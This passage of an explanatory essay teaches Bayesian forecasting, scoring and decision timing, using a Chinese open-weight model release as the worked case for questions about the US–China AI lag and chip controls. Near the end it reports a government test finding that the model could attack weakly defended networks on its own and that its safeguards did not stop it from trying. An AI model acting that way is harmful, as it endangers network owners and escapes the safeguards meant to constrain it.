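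| (c) The Chinese state is sprinting for AGI: 20% | Two independent news organisations document a transfer of chips from companies to one state AGI project | 40% / 1% | 91% | 13% |
| (d) The first to reach AGI gains a decisive, lasting advantage: 25% | One company leads all others on Epoch AI's index by at least 12 months | 30% / 10% | 50% | 21% |
| (e) Chip controls can preserve a lead: 50% | A model trained only on Chinese-made chips comes out within four months of the best American one | 5% / 25% | 17% | 56% |

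The last two columns follow from the others by Bayes' rule. In every row, one outcome raises confidence in the race narrative and the other lowers it, as conservation of expected evidence requires. If every signpost on a forecaster's list would make her more confident in the narrative, she has left out the outcomes that could count against it.

The signpost for (d) tests whether a lead can widen, but not whether the leader could turn it into military dominance, so even a 12-month lead leaves the claim at 50%. The signpost for (b) may never resolve, because METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours in 2026. The forecaster should decide now whether she will void the question or use a named substitute if the measurement is missing. Otherwise she will be tempted to treat its absence as support for what she already believed.

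### Separate what outsiders have verified from what people claim

When K3 came out, the company's own claims were more modest than some of the coverage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) stated that the model's overall performance still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published a day later, relied on rankings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* relays a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

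K3's Arena result was real, but it was a poor guide to how the model would do in mathematics. According to The Decoder, K3 scored 1,679 for building the visible parts of websites and Fable 5 scored 1,631, the first time a Chinese model had led that ranking. If the scores work like chess ratings, voters preferred K3 to Fable 5 about 57% of the time. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 scored about 39% while some American models scored close to 90%.

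Forecasters also need to look at what Moonshot's own tests covered and how they were run. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that the company published and Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 measured vision or work as an agent, and none covered hacking or advanced mathematics. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that Moonshot used three different agent programs, so the models didn't all work under the same conditions. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and gave K3 57 points on its index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores largely supported Moonshot's claims on the kinds of task that the index covers.

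A forecaster has skipped this step if she is using a number and can't say who ran the test.

### Wait when waiting is cheap

Better evidence about K3 arrived within days. On launch day, Axios warned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the model had been available for only hours and that early tests might overstate its reliability in real work. The British and American government institutes published the results of their hacking tests a week after the release. UK AISI had announced that it would put K3 through the same tests as earlier open models once the weights were public, so anyone following the subject knew a fair comparison was coming.

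A week's delay does no harm to a forecast about July 2027, and it saves the forecaster from moving her estimate one way on Thursday and back a week later. To keep waiting from becoming an excuse, she should write down which result she is waiting for and the date on which she will update without it. She should also expect the awaited test to have limits of its own. UK AISI and CAISI called their K3 results preliminary, and the model's overall hacking score came from a single set of 41 tasks.

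### Compare the result with the forecast on record

A release can feel surprising without contradicting anything the forecaster wrote down. Fortune (2026) described K3 as a "Mythos-level model months ahead of schedule", but its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was about 5.5 points below scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. His trend line for Chinese models reached that estimate only in March 2027, with a 90% range from late December to mid-June, so by that measure they had not reached Mythos level early. K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months was also within the range Epoch AI had recorded since 2023, though near the short end.

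People who had relied on the common estimate of six to 12 months had slightly more to revise. Those who felt astonished but had not written down a low probability beforehand were probably reacting to the headlines.

### Use at least three explanations

If a forecaster considers only two explanations, such as "China has caught up" and "K3 is hype", any good result favours the first. A third possibility is that Chinese labs are improving at their usual rate and this model is unusually large, which would lead to good scores without a change in the trend. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4.

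For each explanation, the forecaster estimates how likely the evidence was if that explanation is true. If all the estimates are very low, she is probably missing an explanation. If she can't think of any result that her favourite explanation would have made unlikely, she hasn't yet specified what it claims.

She then updates each question separately. The three calculations below use assumed priors and likelihoods throughout.

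### K3 and the lag in July 2027

K3 came close to the leaders on popular tests in the launch-day results, but later results put it four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index, with large gaps in mathematics and hacking. The estimates in the fifth column are made assuming the launch-day results are already known, so that the forecaster doesn't count the same strength twice.

| Lag in July 2027 | Before K3 | Chance of the launch-day results | After launch day | Chance of the later results | After the later results |
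|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 months | 20% | 0.5 | 32% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 4 to 8 months | 55% | 0.3 | 52% | 0.6 | 69% |
| Over 8 months | 25% | 0.2 | 16% | 0.5 | 17% |

Each step multiplies the probabilities by the likelihoods and rescales them to total 100%. A forecaster who updated on launch day would have raised the chance of a lag under four months from 20% to 32%, then cut it to 14%, while one who waited would have gone straight from 20% to 14%.

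She should then ask how the opposite result would have changed her forecast. If the later tests had not shown those gaps, the chance of a lag under four months would have risen from 32% to 47%. A forecaster who would have dismissed tests without those gaps as unrepresentative should not use the bad results either.

Last, she writes down a reason that could turn out to be wrong: "Lowered because K3 was at least four months behind on the broad index and much weaker in mathematics and hacking. Reverse this if the full hacking tests put it within four months." A reason such as "China keeps improving" is too vague, because it could justify a change in either direction.

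The forecast stays open until July 2027. By late November 2026, Tom's Hardware had suggested that the lag might reach nine months because of tighter chip-rental rules and stronger defences against copying. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data copiers could collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways round them. If the forecaster thinks this news was twice as likely with a lag over eight months as with either of the other outcomes, her probability for that lag rises from 17% to about 30%, which is higher than it was before K3.

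### K3 and the effect of chip controls

Nobody will observe July 2027 without chip controls, so a question about their effect can't resolve directly. The forecaster can still ask which explanation K3 favours, as long as she also keeps a question that can resolve, such as the signpost for (e).

The explanations have to account for how well Chinese labs do with so little computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, ChinaTalk reports. The institute calculated from past trends that this advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese labs recover about half of that by training on American models' outputs. It has little evidence on how much such training helps, so the second figure is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*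 gives the same sixteenfold ratio and a lag of six and a half months.

| Explanation | Before K3 | Chance of K3's results | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls add at least three months to the lag, and copying hides much of this | 35% | 0.4 | 47% |
| Controls add at least three months, and copying matters little | 25% | 0.15 | 13% |
| Controls add less than three months | 40% | 0.3 | 40% |

The total for "controls add at least three months" is still 60% after K3, but the explanation that involves copying now makes up much more of it. The 0.4 reflects K3's uneven scores. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs have copied most in agentic coding, where a model's actions stay visible even when the company hides its reasoning. K3 was strong in that area. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could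 also be a sign of copying. A reader who finds that unconvincing and lowers the 0.4 to 0.3 gets a total of about 54%.

A forecaster who recorded only the total would miss this shift, which matters for policy. If copying hides the effect of the chip controls, stopping the copying would lengthen the lag more than a forecaster would have expected before K3.

### K3 and the arrival of AGI

Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2030. She splits this into 20% for AGI from ever-larger training runs and 10% for AGI from cheap methods many labs can use. The remaining 70% is for a later date. She thinks a model like K3 had a 0.4 chance of appearing in the cheap-methods case and a 0.3 chance in the other two. After K3 appears, her 30% rises to 32%. If no such model had appeared, it would have fallen to 29%.

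The change is small because K3, like R1, followed American models. Moonshot says the new design gives 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, but that is only about six months of progress if efficiency normally improves sixfold a year.

Governments' reactions could matter more for this question than the model itself. Fortune wrote that K3 might lead Washington to loosen its restrictions on American companies, or encourage those who wanted to hold back China's AI sector as much as possible. The forecaster should treat either outcome as separate evidence when it happens, rather than guess at it on launch day.

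### Five similar releases

Suppose five Chinese labs release strong models in one summer. A forecaster gives a 25% chance, or odds of 1:3, to the claim that Chinese labs will draw level with American ones by the end of 2028. She thinks each release is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the releases are independent, she can double her odds for each one. Five doublings multiply the odds by 32, to 32:3, which raises the probability to about 91%.

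Suppose instead that all five labs may have benefited from one new way of training on American models' outputs. She thinks the method had a 60% chance of existing if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. Each lab has a 90% chance of a strong release with the method and a 15% chance without it. The chance of a strong release from any one lab is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 60%, if the claim is true, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 30%, if it is false, so the ratio is still 2. But the chance of strong releases from all five is about 35% if the claim is true and 12% if it is false, a joint ratio of 3. The odds become 3:3, or a probability of 50%.

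The first release or two mostly show that the method exists. After two, the joint ratio is already 2.75, and the other three releases add almost nothing. Before multiplying in another ratio, the forecaster should ask how surprising the next release would be to someone who already knew about the earlier ones.

A shared cause is plausible here. According to Fortune, Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of copying from its models. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese labs to cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader, and points out that they can also buy older training data cheaply and read about methods that others have shown to work. Measurement can also create dependence. If one index overrates the kind of model that Chinese labs build, all five labs' scores will be too high.

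### Score the forecasts that resolve

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple score in 1950. For a question with several possible answers, take the probability p given to each answer, subtract 1 if that answer came true and 0 if it didn't, square the results and add them up:

Brier score = Σ(p − o)², where o is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores 2. Suppose the lag in July 2027 turns out to be six months. The forecast made after K3's later tests, 14%, 69% and 17%, scores 0.14² + 0.31² + 0.17², or 0.14. The forecast from before K3 scores 0.31, so the update will have improved the score. If the lag turns out to be ten months, the updated forecast scores 1.18 and the old one 0.91, so the update will have made the score worse.

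A forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. On a yes-or-no question, if she believes the chance is q but reports p, her expected score is 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q), where lower is better. Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

A forecaster can't learn much about her skill from one question, and even her score on twenty depends partly on luck. If she correctly gives 70% to twenty independent events, she still has about an 11% chance of scoring worse than someone who answers 50% every time. She should compare her average score with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting the historical lag. If she scores only the questions that went well, or keeps moving the deadline on the others, she can't use the average to judge her skill.

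### When to act before the probability changes

Some decisions shouldn't wait for the tests. Consider someone who protects a small company's network. On 16 July 2026 she learned that Moonshot would release K3's weights by 27 July, after which nobody could take them back. Suppose bringing forward a round of security fixes costs $20,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss if attackers used K3 against the company. The fixes are worth buying if the chance of such an attack is above 2%. If she thinks the chance is 5%, and the coming tests could move her estimate anywhere from 3% to 10%, no result would change her decision. She should start the fixes on launch day and keep her estimate at 5% until the test results arrive.

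Tests a week later gave her some reason to be glad she had. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it access, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying.

By contrast, a government thinking of dropping its chip controls should wait. The step would be hard to undo, because sold chips can't easily be recalled, and a week of testing could change the decision.

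Forecasts can also change without affecting a decision. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Someone who would support the same policy whether the lead was two months or 12 doesn't need a better estimate of it. Their support must rest on something else, perhaps claim (d), and evidence about that would be more useful.

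### What the procedure cannot fix

Two careful people can follow every step and still disagree, because the likelihoods are judgements. If one had assigned the same probability to K3's launch-day results under all three lags, her forecast would not have moved that day. If they write their numbers down, they can see where they differ, but they can't tell who is right until enough questions resolve.

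The forecaster also sees only what companies release. ChinaTalk adds two months to the measured American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are a personal estimate that no public test could confirm.

Forecasting scores can't help much with claims that resolve only once. The most important question in the race narrative is whether the first country to build superintelligence gains lasting dominance, and nobody will get a second attempt at forecasting it. Good scores on questions about model releases are some evidence of sound judgement, but they measure skill at predicting release dates and test results.

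A forecaster with something to gain can also abuse the procedure by choosing questions she expects to get right. Letting someone who disagrees with her write half of the questions could reduce this problem.
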